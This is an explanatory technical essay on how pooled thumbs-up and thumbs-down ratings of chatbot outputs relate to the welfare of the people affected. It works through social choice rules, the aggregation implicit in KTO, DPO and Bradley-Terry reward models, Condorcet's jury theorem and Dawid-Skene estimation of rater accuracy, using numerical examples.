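# Aggregating thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a measure of welfare for AI outputs

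## What a thumbs-up records and what counts as serving those affected

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. Users press them, paid annotators answer similar yes-or-no questions about sample outputs, and developers pool the answers into a score. Some developers then train models on that score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for instance, describes a reward model (a model that learns from human judgements to score outputs) fitted to users' binary reactions. When developers train a system this way, it matters whether the output with the most approval also does the most good for the people it affects.

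The problem belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn individual votes, preferences or levels of welfare into one collective decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should borrow from this field, because current practice leaves open which people judge the outputs, what criteria they use, how developers combine the judgements, and how those judgements relate to what people want.

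### From benefits to ratings

When many people read and rate a single chatbot response, a, each person i gets a benefit u_i(a) from it, where zero means the response makes no difference to that person and a negative number means harm. Person i gives a thumbs-up if this benefit reaches their approval threshold, t_i, so that u_i(a) ≥ t_i, and a thumbs-down otherwise.

This is a standard way to model a yes-or-no judgement. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to study which options a society should consent to. The rule also fits approval voting, which Brams and Fishburn proposed in 1978. Voters approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this as a kind of pass/fail grading.

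Two quantities follow from the notation.

- The approval rate of a is the share of its raters for whom u_i(a) ≥ t_i.
- The utilitarian welfare of a is the average of u_i(a) over all affected persons, meaning everyone whose life the output makes better or worse, whether or not they rate it.

Approval rate and total welfare can rank outputs differently. Suppose 100 people rate two outputs, and each person gives a thumbs-up to an output that benefits them and a thumbs-down to one that harms them. Output A benefits 60 people by 1 unit of welfare each and harms 40 by 3 each. Output B benefits 45 people by 3 each and harms 55 by 1 each. A gets 60% approval, but its total welfare is 60 × 1 − 40 × 3 = −60. B gets 45% approval, and its total welfare is 45 × 3 − 55 × 1 = +80. A developer who chose by approval rate would ship A, even though it does net harm and B does net good.

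Let p be the approval rate, g the average gain among people who approve, and h the average loss among people who disapprove. If ratings are accurate and approval thresholds are zero, average welfare equals p × g − (1 − p) × h. The ratings measure only p. If g and h both equal the same constant k for every output, this simplifies to k(2p − 1), and the output with the highest approval rate also has the highest average welfare. The example doesn't meet that condition, because g is 1 and h is 3 for A, while g is 3 and h is 1 for B.

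### Why average benefit, and what else one might want

The usual justification for taking the average as the target is a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem assumes that each person's ranking of risky prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, that the overall ranking obeys them too, and that a prospect at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. Under these assumptions, the overall ranking must match a ranking by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with every weight positive.

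For a fixed population, ranking by total utility and ranking by average utility give the same order, as Harsanyi (2008) notes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. In language model research, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) adopt the population's average utility as their target in *The Sign Estimator* and cite Harsanyi as the justification.

How much the theorem proves is disputed. The economist Amartya Sen objected that its utilities are numbers constructed to represent choices between gambles, and that nothing in the proof makes them a measure of how well anyone's life goes. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply formally in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They assume an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's welfare, and whose ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. They then show that anyone else who accepts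 those conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted version of the same sum. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that before decision theory, "well-being" never had a precise enough scale for Harsanyi to have confused it with something else.

Neither defence shows that everyone should have equal weight. Counting each affected person once is a further moral commitment, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the mathematics. The sum also makes sense only if one person's gain and another's loss are measured in the same units. Harsanyi thought people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and that the comparisons are meaningful even when people get them wrong. People who press a thumbs-up button are not asked to compare their gain or loss with anyone else's.

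One rival target is the welfare of the worst-off. Under the maximin rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, the better of two outputs is the one whose worst-off person fares better. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies this rule to groups instead of individuals, training language models to maximize the expected reward of whichever group does worst. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compares the average and worst-off objectives and finds that, in its framework, additional data reduce the error in both at the same rate. If that holds more widely, developers cannot justify preferring the average on the grounds that its error shrinks faster.

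Another rival is acceptability to every group. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, offer a simple measure of this called max-min agreement, which scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. They used it in a dialogue among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, together with the algorithm behind Community Notes, the feature on X that shows a note only if people on both sides of the political spectrum find it helpful. The dialogue produced statements with at least 84% agreement on every side.

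Dong and colleagues propose a stricter safeguard that does not require defining groups in advance. Under their rule, a coalition of 20% of the population can block an option if none of its members approves it and they all agree that more than 80% of the available options are better.

Here is how the criteria treat the two outputs.

| Criterion | What one must know about people | Output A | Output B | Choice |
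|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, thresholds at zero | Whether each person gains or loses | 60% | 45% | A |
| Average benefit | Sizes of gains and losses, in common units | −0.6 | +0.8 | B |
| Worst-off person | Levels of welfare, on a common scale | −3 | −1 | B |
| Lowest approval rate in any group | Approvals, and who belongs to which group | Varies | Varies | Depends on the groups |

The last row needs a word of explanation. Split the 100 people into two groups of 50. If A's 60 approvals divide evenly, A scores 60% and beats B, which can score at most 45%. If all 50 people in one group approve A and only 10 in the other do, A scores 20%, and B wins with its approvals spread 22 and 23. Developers can compute this criterion straight from thumbs, which is a practical attraction, but within each group it is still a count and has a count's faults. (The worst-off row treats zero as the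 same starting point for everybody. If some people were already badly off, one would have to add that in.)

The first row also has a counterpart in welfare economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "head-count" rule, modelled on a crude measure of poverty, which ranks an option higher if it leaves fewer people below zero. Ranking by approval rate with all thresholds at zero is the same rule, apart from the tie-breaker. The rule requires very little information, and the encyclopedia rates it as less compelling than the utilitarian or the maximin rule.

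### Four ways the count can mislead

A count of thumbs can mismeasure welfare because it leaves out intensity, or because raters share errors, apply different thresholds, or are not the people affected. Each of these faults can occur without the others, and fixing one may not help with the rest, but people often lump them together by calling ratings "noisy" or "biased".

The count in the example above picks A because it ignores intensity, recording a loss of 3 and a gain of 1 as one button press each. This happens even though everyone judges their own benefit correctly and uses the same threshold, and everyone affected gets a vote. Dong and colleagues observe that an approval score does not distinguish mild disapproval scattered across a population from a cohesive minority that ranks an option near the bottom. Sometimes intensity is collected and then discarded. *Granular feedback merits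 sophisticated aggregation* (2025) looks at major open-source projects in which annotators compared two responses and reported how strongly they preferred one. The developers reduced those answers to two or three categories and in effect averaged them before training the reward model.

Raters can also misjudge their own benefit, and these errors do more damage when they are shared. If each of the 100 raters independently presses the wrong button one time in ten, A's expected approval falls from 60% to 58% and B's rises from 45% to 46%, so A still ranks first. But if A contains a confident, false piece of advice, and 30 of the 40 people it harms believe it, A's approval rises to 90% while its total welfare stays at −60. Adding a thousand raters of the same kind would only make the 90% more precise. This is why Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a large majority is almost surely right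 about a question of fact, assumes that voters judge independently as well as that each is better than chance.

Thresholds can change the result even without any error or any change in anyone's benefit. If every threshold in the example rises from 0 to 2, nobody approves A, because its beneficiaries gain only 1, while B keeps all 45 of its approvals. If every threshold falls to −2, as it might with very forgiving raters, B gets 100% approval and A gets 60%. A's victory therefore depended on thresholds being near zero, and the buttons have no label instructing raters to use such a threshold.

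The problem is worse when raters have different thresholds for giving a thumbs-up. An output that benefits everyone by 1 gets 50% approval if half its raters require a benefit of at least 2 and the rest approve of any benefit. An output that benefits everyone by only 0.5 gets 100% approval if all its raters approve of any benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about grading in general, noting that some voters are tougher graders than others and that adding up grades is meaningful only if a grade means the same thing to everyone who gives it.

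Finally, the raters may not be the people affected. Suppose the 60 people who gain from A are the chatbot's users and the 40 who lose never see the conversation, perhaps because A is a persuasive but misleading sales letter sent to them. A now has 100% approval, but its total welfare is still −60. Conitzer and colleagues start from the affected population and treat the people who give feedback as, at best, a representative sample of it. They add that some of those affected, such as small children and non-human animals, would need others to speak for them. In practice, developers have typically recruited evaluators through crowd-work platforms and labelling firms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model fitted to the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors reflects an implicit aggregation rule (a procedure for turning many people's judgements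 into one score) rather than society's preferences.

### Rating one output and comparing two

Much of the theory on learning from human feedback concerns pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two outputs and says which is better. The answer is one bit, as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the two formats are not interchangeable because a comparison does not depend on the rater's threshold t_i. Person i prefers a to b when u_i(a) > u_i(b), so a strict rater and a lenient one with the same benefits will give the same answer.

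The comparison loses the zero point that separates benefit from harm. Someone harmed by both outputs must still choose one, and the developer can't tell from that choice that showing neither would have been better.

The two formats can also disagree about A and B. The number of people who prefer A depends on how many benefit from both outputs, which the approval rates don't show. If the overlap is what chance would produce, 27 people benefit from both, 33 from A only, 18 from B only and 22 from neither. Only the 33 prefer A, while the other 67 prefer B, including the 22 who lose from both but lose less from B. A majority comparison therefore correctly favors B, although the approval rate favored A. With the smallest possible overlap, 5 people, the comparison also wrongly favors A, by 55 to 45.

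Like ratings, comparisons between responses don't record how strongly users feel, and the resulting loss of welfare has no upper limit. Aouad and colleagues give a case in which 70% of users mildly prefer one response and 30% strongly prefer the other. A standard reward model fitted to these comparisons scores the majority's response higher, however much the minority stands to lose.

Paired preferences and thumbs ratings do seem close in one respect. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a controlled experiment on a toy dataset. The researchers trained one reward model on paired preferences and another on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of separate conversations, then tested how well each ranked different responses to the same prompt. The model trained on pairs did better, but its lead shrank as the data grew and became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. This result is useful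 for choosing which data to collect, but it concerns how well a model predicts which response people will favour. A model that predicted this perfectly would still rank A above B whenever most people do.

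## What a model trained on pooled ratings learns to maximise

Training a model on many people's judgements always applies an aggregation rule, whether or not the developers chose one. The rule follows from the loss function, the formula that measures how badly a model fits its training data. Training adjusts the model to minimise the loss, so one can find the rule by working out which scores give the smallest loss when raters disagree.

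### Fitting a classifier to thumbs

The simplest approach is to pool all the ratings and train a classifier on them. For each output, the classifier gives a score s, which estimates the probability that a rater will press thumbs-up. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log s for each thumbs-up and −log(1 − s) for each thumbs-down. This loss is large for confident mistakes. If the classifier gives a score of 0.99 and the rater presses thumbs-down, the loss is 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0.5.

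Suppose n people rate an output and a share p of them approve. The total loss on that output is

L(s) = −n[p log s + (1 − p) log(1 − s)],

and its derivative is n(s − p) / [s(1 − s)]. This is negative when s is below p and positive when s is above p, so the loss is smallest at s = p. For output A from the earlier example, with 60 approvals out of 100, the loss is 69.3 at a score of 0.5, 67.3 at 0.6 and 77.8 at 0.8.

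A classifier flexible enough to give each output its own score will learn that output's approval rate, the share of its ratings that are thumbs-up. If the same people rate every output, ranking outputs by this score is approval voting. If different people rate different outputs, each output has its own group of voters, and people who rate nothing have no vote. More data and a better fit only bring the score closer to the approval rate.

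A chatbot usually shows each response to only one user, so the classifier has to generalise from ratings of similar responses. If it can't tell two outputs apart, it gives both the approval rate of their combined ratings. For example, if one output has ninety ratings with 80% approval and the other has ten with 20%, both score 74%, which is far too high for the second.

Developers also decide what counts as a rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, trains a classifier with cross-entropy on heart reactions, labelling a response 1 if it received a heart and 0 otherwise. A response that users ignored therefore gets the same label as one they disliked. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers repeated the positive examples until they made up 10% of the training data. This gives each response with a heart about 111 times the weight of each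 one without. An output with a true rate of 0.1% then gets a score of 10%, and one with a true rate of 0.2% gets 18%. The outputs stay in the same order, but the distances between their scores change, which matters once developers train a chatbot to raise the score.

### Training directly on thumbs

Developers can also skip the classifier and train the chatbot itself on the labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, in *KTO*. They based it on prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge risky outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains.

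The KTO loss for a single rating is

- λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z))] for a thumbs-up
- λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − r))] for a thumbs-down.

The terms work as follows.

- r is the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives the output, divided by the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. It is positive if training has made the output more likely.
- z is the reference point, the average of r over the outputs the model now produces. Computing it exactly is slow, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with outputs that belong to other prompts in the same batch, and treats any negative estimate as zero.
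- σ is the logistic function, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
- β controls how quickly further changes in r stop mattering. The default is 0.1.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable outputs. Both are 1 by default.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of an output and z is zero. Then r is log 2, or 0.69, and with the default settings the loss is 0.483 for a thumbs-up and 0.517 for a thumbs-down. Raising the probability further would lower the loss for a thumbs-up and raise it for a thumbs-down.

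Ethayarajh and colleagues describe KTO as directly maximising the utility of a model's outputs, but KTO applies the curve from prospect theory to log-probabilities, not to how much each rater gains or loses. Its reference point, z, depends on the model rather than on any rater's approval threshold. The default weights also leave out loss aversion, although Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gambles was that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains.

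What does KTO do when raters disagree? If a share p approves of an output, its average loss is a constant plus

[(1 − p)λ_U − pλ_D] × σ(β(r − z)).

When the bracket is negative, a higher r lowers the loss, so training makes the output more likely. This happens when p is greater than λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). With equal weights the cutoff is 50%, so training would make output A, with 60% approval, more likely and output B, with 45%, less likely. A cross-entropy classifier's prediction settles at the approval rate, but KTO has no such resting point and keeps pushing r in the majority's direction, with less force as the curve flattens.

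The weights, which developers might treat as a technical setting, therefore determine the approval rate above which training reinforces an output. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ_D times the number of desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of undesirable ones. At a ratio of exactly 1, the cutoff equals the average approval rate in the data. Suppose 90% of all thumbs are up. Equal weights put the cutoff at 50%, so training reinforces an output with 60% approval even though raters like it much less than the typical output. Balanced weights raise the cutoff to 90%, and training suppresses that output. When there is one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, the recommended weights put the cutoff between about 6% and 9%.

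### Contradictory labels

The main alternative to KTO is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairwise comparisons. Its loss is −log σ(β(r_w − r_l)), where r_w and r_l are the values of r for the winner and the loser. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a theorem about how the two methods handle contradictory data. The theorem covers one prompt with two outputs, a and b, where a fraction p > 1/2 of the comparisons favour a and the rest favour b. They apply KTO by turning each comparison into a thumbs-up for the winner and a thumbs-down for the loser.

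The paper shows that with equal weights, the KTO update makes a more likely relative to b. It also gives a stronger version, in which the best KTO policy (the set of probabilities with which a model gives each output) produces only a. The proof of the stronger version assumes that the loss falls as r increases for a and rises as r increases for b, which holds when the reference point stays fixed.

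Under DPO, the best policy has

π(a)/π(b) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) × π_ref(a)/π_ref(b).

The trained model favours b, the minority's choice, if the reference model prefers b strongly enough. The strength required depends on the size of the majority and on β. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority multiplies the odds of a by about 58, so the reference model must prefer b by more than 58 to 1 for the trained model to favour b. A 51% majority multiplies the odds by only 1.5. This failure therefore occurs only with narrow majorities, strongly skewed reference models or large values of β.

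The theorem also covers a narrower case than most thumbs data. Splitting a comparison into a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down forces the approval rates of a and b to add up to 100%, but real raters can approve of both outputs or neither. Following the majority is an advantage only if the majority should decide, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that resolving contradictions this way conflicts with many theories of fairness, including Rawls's.

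"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compares KTO with DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to judge the responses. When the models had not first been fine-tuned on good examples, KTO beat DPO on the Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. Human judges preferred a KTO-trained Mistral model's responses to the dataset's reference answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a DPO-trained one, in 214 comparisons each.

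Most of this training data consisted of comparisons that the researchers had split into separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. To check whether KTO relied on the pairing, they kept only one output per prompt. This removed 72% of the data in one test, and KTO still outperformed DPO, which is good evidence that single labels are enough to train a capable model. But the remaining labels still came from comparisons, so the test doesn't show how well KTO works when users have different standards for pressing a button.

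*MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models and describes the method's separate treatment of positive and negative labels as robust to imbalance. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which deals with image generators, calls KTO resilient to noisy data but cites the original KTO paper for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

In theory, KTO should have some resilience to mistaken labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that an example's influence on training approaches zero as r − z becomes very large or very negative, so training largely ignores a label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned. But they point out that KTO can also ignore examples that are hard to learn but important. A rater with unusual needs could supply such examples.

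### Comparisons and the Borda count

Most reward models learn from comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a rater preferring y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score the reward model gives an output. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every output for a prompt changes none of the predicted comparisons. The comparisons therefore can't determine which score marks the zero point between benefit and harm.

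When raters disagree, the fitted scores follow the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An output's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another output drawn at random from the pool of comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof and trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

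Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, and give each output its own freely adjustable score. With unlimited data, the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to the average, over outputs z drawn from the pool, of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z).

This average is zero at the minimum, so the average of P(y ≻ z), which is the Borda score of y, must equal the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)). The second average is a function f of r(y), and f is the same for every output. Since σ is strictly increasing, f is too, so one output has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

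For example, suppose 55 raters rank three outputs X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 45 rank them Y, Z, X.

| Output | Borda score | Fitted Bradley-Terry score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 55% | 0.99 | 2 |
| Y | 72.5% | 1.52 | 1 |
| Z | 22.5% | 0 | 0 |

The reward model ranks Y first because everyone prefers Y to Z, even though raters prefer X to Y by 55 to 45. If the developers had left Z out of the comparisons, X would have ranked first. Halpern and colleagues note that this is a particular problem for language models, which easily produce many near-copies of one answer, and that the number of copies in the pool can change the learned scores. Approval rates avoid this problem as long as raters keep their thresholds fixed, because each output's rate depends only on its own ratings.

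Thumbs data could favour either X or Y here. If each rater approves only their first choice, X wins by 55% to 45%. If each rater approves their top two, Y wins by 100% to 55%.

The proof also assumes that the reward model can give each output any score. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study models that can't, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. They construct cases in which every voter prefers one output to another but the fitted model scores it lower, which the Borda count would never do. In their polynomial example, the voters disagree about every pair except one, and the model gets that pair wrong. This can happen because a limited model has to trade off its fit to different comparisons, and getting a unanimous one wrong can improve its fit to the others. Their voters are principles such as helpfulness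 and harmlessness rather than people, but the mathematics is the same.

### Taking a majority vote first

Developers sometimes collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's answer, so a 55–45 result is recorded the same way as a 100–0 result. In the Borda proof, this replaces each P(y ≻ z) with 1 if y wins the majority and 0 if it loses. Averaging these values gives the share of contests that y wins, so the fitted scores rank outputs by their number of majority wins. This is the Copeland rule, and in the example it puts X first.

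When the majorities form a consistent order, as they do here, no finite scores fit the ones and zeros perfectly, and the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. Adding a small penalty for large scores keeps them finite without changing the order.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend this kind of training because it respects majorities. If one output beats every other in a majority vote, the Copeland rule always ranks it first, but the Borda count may not. They also offer a reason why ordinary reward modelling works well in practice. Developers usually pay for only one label per pair, so the data already consist of ones and zeros. They prove that if exactly one person labels each pair, standard training ranks first any output that wins all its comparisons.

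This guarantee applies to the labels in the dataset, not to the population. If one randomly chosen rater labels each pair, the "majority" is a single person, and Y would beat X in the example 45% of the time. A reward model that generalises across many similar prompts would also tend to average those single labels, which brings back the original shares and therefore the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of standard training largely incidental, a result of the cost of labels.

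If developers reduce each output's ratings to the majority rating before training a classifier, every output with more than 50% approval gets a target of 1. These targets don't train the classifier to rank an output with 99% approval above one with 51%.

### From scores to behaviour

A reward model scores outputs, so developers must then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. The usual objective is the chatbot's average score minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, the version before this training. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log[π(y)/π_base(y)] over the chatbot's outputs.

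Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives the best policy:

π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / C,

where C is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. For two outputs, this means that

π(a)/π(b) = π_base(a)/π_base(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

The gap between the scores is divided by β and then exponentiated, so a small gap can have a large effect when the penalty is weak. The table covers the case where the score is the approval rate and the base model produces the two outputs equally often.

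| Approval rates | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 58% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 88.1% |
| 60% and 45% | 53.7% | 81.8% | over 99.99% |

Each entry is the probability that the trained chatbot gives the output with the higher approval rate. The second row uses the approval rates of A and B from the earlier example. At β = 0.1, training raises the chatbot's probability of giving A from 50% to 82%, and the average benefit to those affected falls from +0.10 to −0.34.

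The chatbot's behaviour also depends on the scale of the score, so knowing that a classifier ranks outputs by approval rate is not enough to predict it. Many classifiers compute the log-odds of approval, log(p/(1 − p)), before converting them into a probability. Log-odds and probabilities rank outputs identically, but the gap between A and B is 0.15 in probability and 0.61 in log-odds. At β = 0.1, the chatbot gives A 82% of the time if developers use the probability as the reward, and 99.8% of the time if they use the log-odds.

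The base model also affects the result. If it gives B 20 times as often as A, training on approval rates at β = 0.1 raises the probability of A from about 5% to only 18%. The same formula applies to DPO when labels contradict each other. If a share p prefers a, the Bradley-Terry gap that fits the data is log(p/(1 − p)), and putting this gap into the formula gives DPO's best policy exactly. When that policy favours the minority's choice, it does so because the penalty has kept it close to a base model that strongly favoured that choice, not because the votes were miscounted.

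Training also magnifies chance differences. With 100 independent ratings, an approval rate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a 2-point lead could easily be luck. Yet at β = 0.01, that lead is enough to train a chatbot to give the higher-rated output about seven times as often as the other.

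## The view that ratings are noisy reports of one right answer

Calculating a standard error for an approval rate treats the raters as a sample used to estimate the approval rate of the whole population. Another view treats raters as measuring instruments, because many outputs raise a question with a right answer. A claim about a drug interaction is true or false, a piece of code runs or crashes, and advice about mixing cleaning products is dangerous or safe. A rater who gets such a question wrong has made a mistake, just as a thermometer can give a wrong reading. The usual remedies for inaccurate instruments are to take more readings and to rely more on the instruments that have proved accurate, and both apply to raters.

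On this view, if 60 people rate an output thumbs-up and 40 rate it thumbs-down, one of the two groups is wrong, rather than the output being good for 60 people and bad for 40. This would also justify reducing each output's ratings to the majority answer before training, since a true claim is equally true whether 51% or 99% of raters approve of it.

Pooling ratings is most useful when answers are hard to check directly. A developer can't ask a toxicologist to read every answer about household chemicals, so pooled ratings help more there than with code, which the developer can run.

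### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, his theorem concerns a yes-or-no question with a right answer and makes two assumptions.

- Competence: whichever answer is right, each rater gives it with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2.
- Independence: once the right answer is fixed, one rater's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.

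Under the theorem's assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single rater, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

To see why larger groups do better, take an odd number of raters, 2k + 1, and add two more. The newcomers change the result only if the original vote was decided by a single vote and both of them side with the losers. Writing q for 1 − p and C for the number of ways to choose which k of the 2k + 1 raters are in the minority, they correct a wrong majority with probability C × p^k × q^(k+1) × p², and overturn a right one with probability C × p^(k+1) × q^k × q². The first minus the second is

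C × (pq)^(k+1) × (p − q),

which is positive exactly when p is above 1/2. For raters who are right 60% of the time, going from one to three adds 0.048, which takes the majority's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.648.

Accuracy approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers. The share of raters who are right has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. The majority can fail only if this share is 1/2 or less. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of that is at most p(1 − p)/[n(p − 1/2)²], which shrinks to zero as n grows.

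| Accuracy of each rater | 1 rater | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The entries are the probabilities that the majority is right. Raters who are barely better than chance can still form a reliable majority, but at 51% accuracy it takes about 10,000 of them to reach 0.98. When accuracy is below one half, the same proof shows that a larger group is more likely to be wrong. If a persuasive false claim about vaccines fools 60% of its readers, a majority of 101 readers will reject it only 2% of the time.

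"Whichever answer is right" means that raters must do better than chance on sound outputs and on unsound ones separately. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's outputs are sound, and a rater approves everything. That rater is right 90% of the time but never catches an unsound output, and neither does a majority of such raters, however many there are.

The theorem applies to pairwise comparisons as well as binary ratings, as long as one of the two outputs really is better and raters are trying to say which.

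### When some raters are better than others

Condorcet assumed that all voters are equally skilled. When raters differ in skill, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and they vote independently, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls unequal competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better.

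The solution is to weight the votes. Let p_i be the accuracy of rater i, and suppose that yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes. A yes from rater i is p_i/(1 − p_i) times as likely if the right answer is yes as it is if the right answer is no. A no from the same rater shifts the odds by the same factor in the other direction. Because the raters are independent, one can multiply these factors together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

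log-odds of yes = (sum of w_i over raters who said yes) − (sum of w_i over raters who said no), where w_i = log(p_i/(1 − p_i)).

If raters err independently, each vote can be weighted by the log-odds that its rater is right, with yes votes added and no votes subtracted. Choosing yes when the total is positive picks the likelier answer for every possible pattern of votes, so no other rule can be right more often. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in 1982. If yes and no are not equally likely beforehand, one adds the prior log-odds of yes to the total.

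A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six raters at 60% to outvote one at 90%. A rater at 50% has a weight of zero. Below 50% the weight is negative, which amounts to reversing that person's vote (*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, 2021).

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, bound the probability that the weighted vote is wrong. Each rater contributes (p_i − 1/2) × w_i to a total, Φ, and the probability of error is at most exp(−Φ/2). They also prove a lower bound, so that probability is small only if Φ is large. A rater who is right 90% of the time contributes 0.88 to Φ, about as much as 22 raters who are right 60% of the time, who contribute 0.041 each.

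Developers have to estimate each rater's accuracy, and with small samples the formula can give extreme weights. A rater who gets three out of three test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus 1/2, which gives this rater 0.5. However, an outstanding rater can then no longer decide the vote alone.

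### Estimating skill without an answer key

Test questions need known answers, which developers often lack. Surprisingly, patterns of agreement can take their place. If raters a and b make independent mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p_a − 1)(2p_b − 1).

Call the left-hand side c_ab. Two raters give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three raters give three equations, and

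(2p_a − 1)² = c_ab × c_ac / c_bc.

Suppose a and b agree on 74% of outputs, a and c on 58%, and b and c on 56%. Then c_ab is 0.48, c_ac is 0.16 and c_bc is 0.12, so (2p_a − 1)² is 0.64 and rater a is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for b and 60% for c. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses this relation to get first estimates of accuracy, then refines them with the more widely used method described next.

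*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced that method to deal with errors in patients' medical records. The algorithm alternates between guessing the right answers and estimating each rater's accuracy. In the example below, five raters say whether the main claim in each of eight outputs is true.

| Output | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli | Majority | Final answer |
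|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 6 | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

The easiest version to work through by hand resembles *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), which starts from the majority vote and assigns each output one definite answer at every stage.

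1. Take the majority's answers as provisionally right.
2. Score each rater against them, adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one so that nobody gets an infinite weight. Ann, Ben and Cal each match on 7 of 8, which gives (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 80%. Dee and Eli match on 5, which gives 60%.
3. Vote again with log-odds weights, which are 1.39 for Ann, Ben and Cal and 0.41 for Dee and Eli. On output 8, Ann and Ben's no has a weight of 2.77, against 2.20 for the other three, so the answer changes to no. The other seven answers stay the same.
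4. Score everyone again. Ann and Ben rise to 90%, Cal falls to 70%, and Dee and Eli fall to 50%, so their votes no longer count.
5. Vote again. Nothing changes, and the algorithm stops.

The original algorithm keeps probabilities instead of definite answers. With the same starting accuracies, it puts the probability that output 8's claim is false at 64% after one round and 90% after two. Keeping probabilities can change the answer. If Cal had said no on output 7, his record against the majority would have been perfect, his weight would have risen to 2.20, and the version with definite answers would have stayed with yes on output 8. The version with probabilities would have put the probability of no at 44% at first and 75% a round later.

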